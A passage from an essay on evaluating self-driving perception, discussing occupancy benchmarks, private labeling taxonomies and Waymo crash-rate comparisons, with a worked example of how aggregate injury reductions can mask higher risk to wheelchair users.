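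This tests what is missing from a taxonomy more directly than anything in a conventional benchmark does. It also replaces one human judgment with another, because someone had to decide which objects were hazards and which were nuisances. Its set of about 200 videos can show that a system fails on strange objects in general, but it has too few to support a claim about a particular group. A wheelchair user crossing the road in an orderly way might not be considered a hazard, so she could be missing here too.

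#### Obstacles without a class

The last option is to test only whether something is there. Fong and colleagues describe benchmarks that divide the scene into a three-dimensional grid and label each cell. For two such benchmarks built on nuScenes, Occ3D-nuScenes and OpenOcc, software generates most of the labels. It combines many lidar scans into a denser cloud, traces the line of sight from each camera to find which cells are visible and which are empty, and then fills in gaps. These benchmarks also require a class for each cell, but a developer could ignore the class and score only occupancy.

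In that test, a wheelchair user occupies some cells, and a model that reports those cells as empty is wrong. Annotators don't have to choose a class for her. The same is true of a gate, a fallen branch or a deer, so this is the best of these tests for finding objects that a class list omits.

An occupancy test is limited because driving depends on more than which space is occupied. A child and a mailbox on the sidewalk can fill about the same number of cells, but only the child might run into the road. Occupancy also doesn't specify what a car is allowed to hit. The Waymo car that struck a utility pole in Phoenix had detected the pole and given it a low damage score, so an occupancy test would probably have recorded a success.

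### Private taxonomies and crash rates

A robotaxi company could reply that all of this concerns academic benchmarks, and that no company deploys a car because it did well on nuScenes. Companies have their own data, longer guidelines and finer classes. Argoverse 2 offers some evidence for this, since its 26 classes, including one for wheelchairs, came from a company that was building self-driving cars. An engineer with a private fleet can also search for a thousand wheelchair users, while HUMAINT had only about 59.

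The reply is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and a private test has the same limitation as a public one. If a company's annotators use one guideline for both training and test data, the test results won't show a mistake in that guideline, however many classes it has.

Whether a crash happens doesn't depend on anyone's labels. If a car hits a person, it is a crash whether the taxonomy classes her as a pedestrian, a rider or void. Crash rates therefore test the whole system by what happens on the road, not by a labeling guideline, and by this measure Waymo has done well. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Even allowing for some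 error in the human estimates, a company probably couldn't achieve this with a perception system that often failed to notice people.

It says much less about rare groups, for the same reason that overall recall does. Take a distance over which human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians, and suppose that one in 500 of those pedestrians uses a wheelchair. We would expect human drivers to injure 0.2 wheelchair users. Now suppose a robotaxi is 92% safer for everyone else but five times as dangerous for wheelchair users:

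| | People on foot injured | Wheelchair users injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 99.8 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Robotaxi | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The company could truthfully report 91% fewer injuries, and there would be a 37% chance that its cars had not yet injured a wheelchair user. As a rule of thumb, seeing no crashes is good evidence against a given crash rate only if we would expect at least three crashes at that rate. By that rule, the company would have to drive 15 times as far without hitting a wheelchair user to show that its robotaxi was no more dangerous to wheelchair users than a human driver.

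Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by 2026, so its evidence is much stronger than before and may already be enough for common groups such as cyclists. For wheelchair users, a company would learn more from a few hundred staged crossings on a closed track than from waiting to accumulate more miles.

Crash records use categories too. Calculating a separate rate for wheelchair users depends on what the police wrote down and how an agency coded it. The US government's database of fatal crashes has a code for people on "personal conveyances", which covers wheelchairs together with skateboards and scooters.

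Crash rates also leave out failures that happened to do no harm. Waymo knew of no collisions from its cars' illegal passes of school buses in Austin, so a comparison of injury crashes counts those passes as safe driving.
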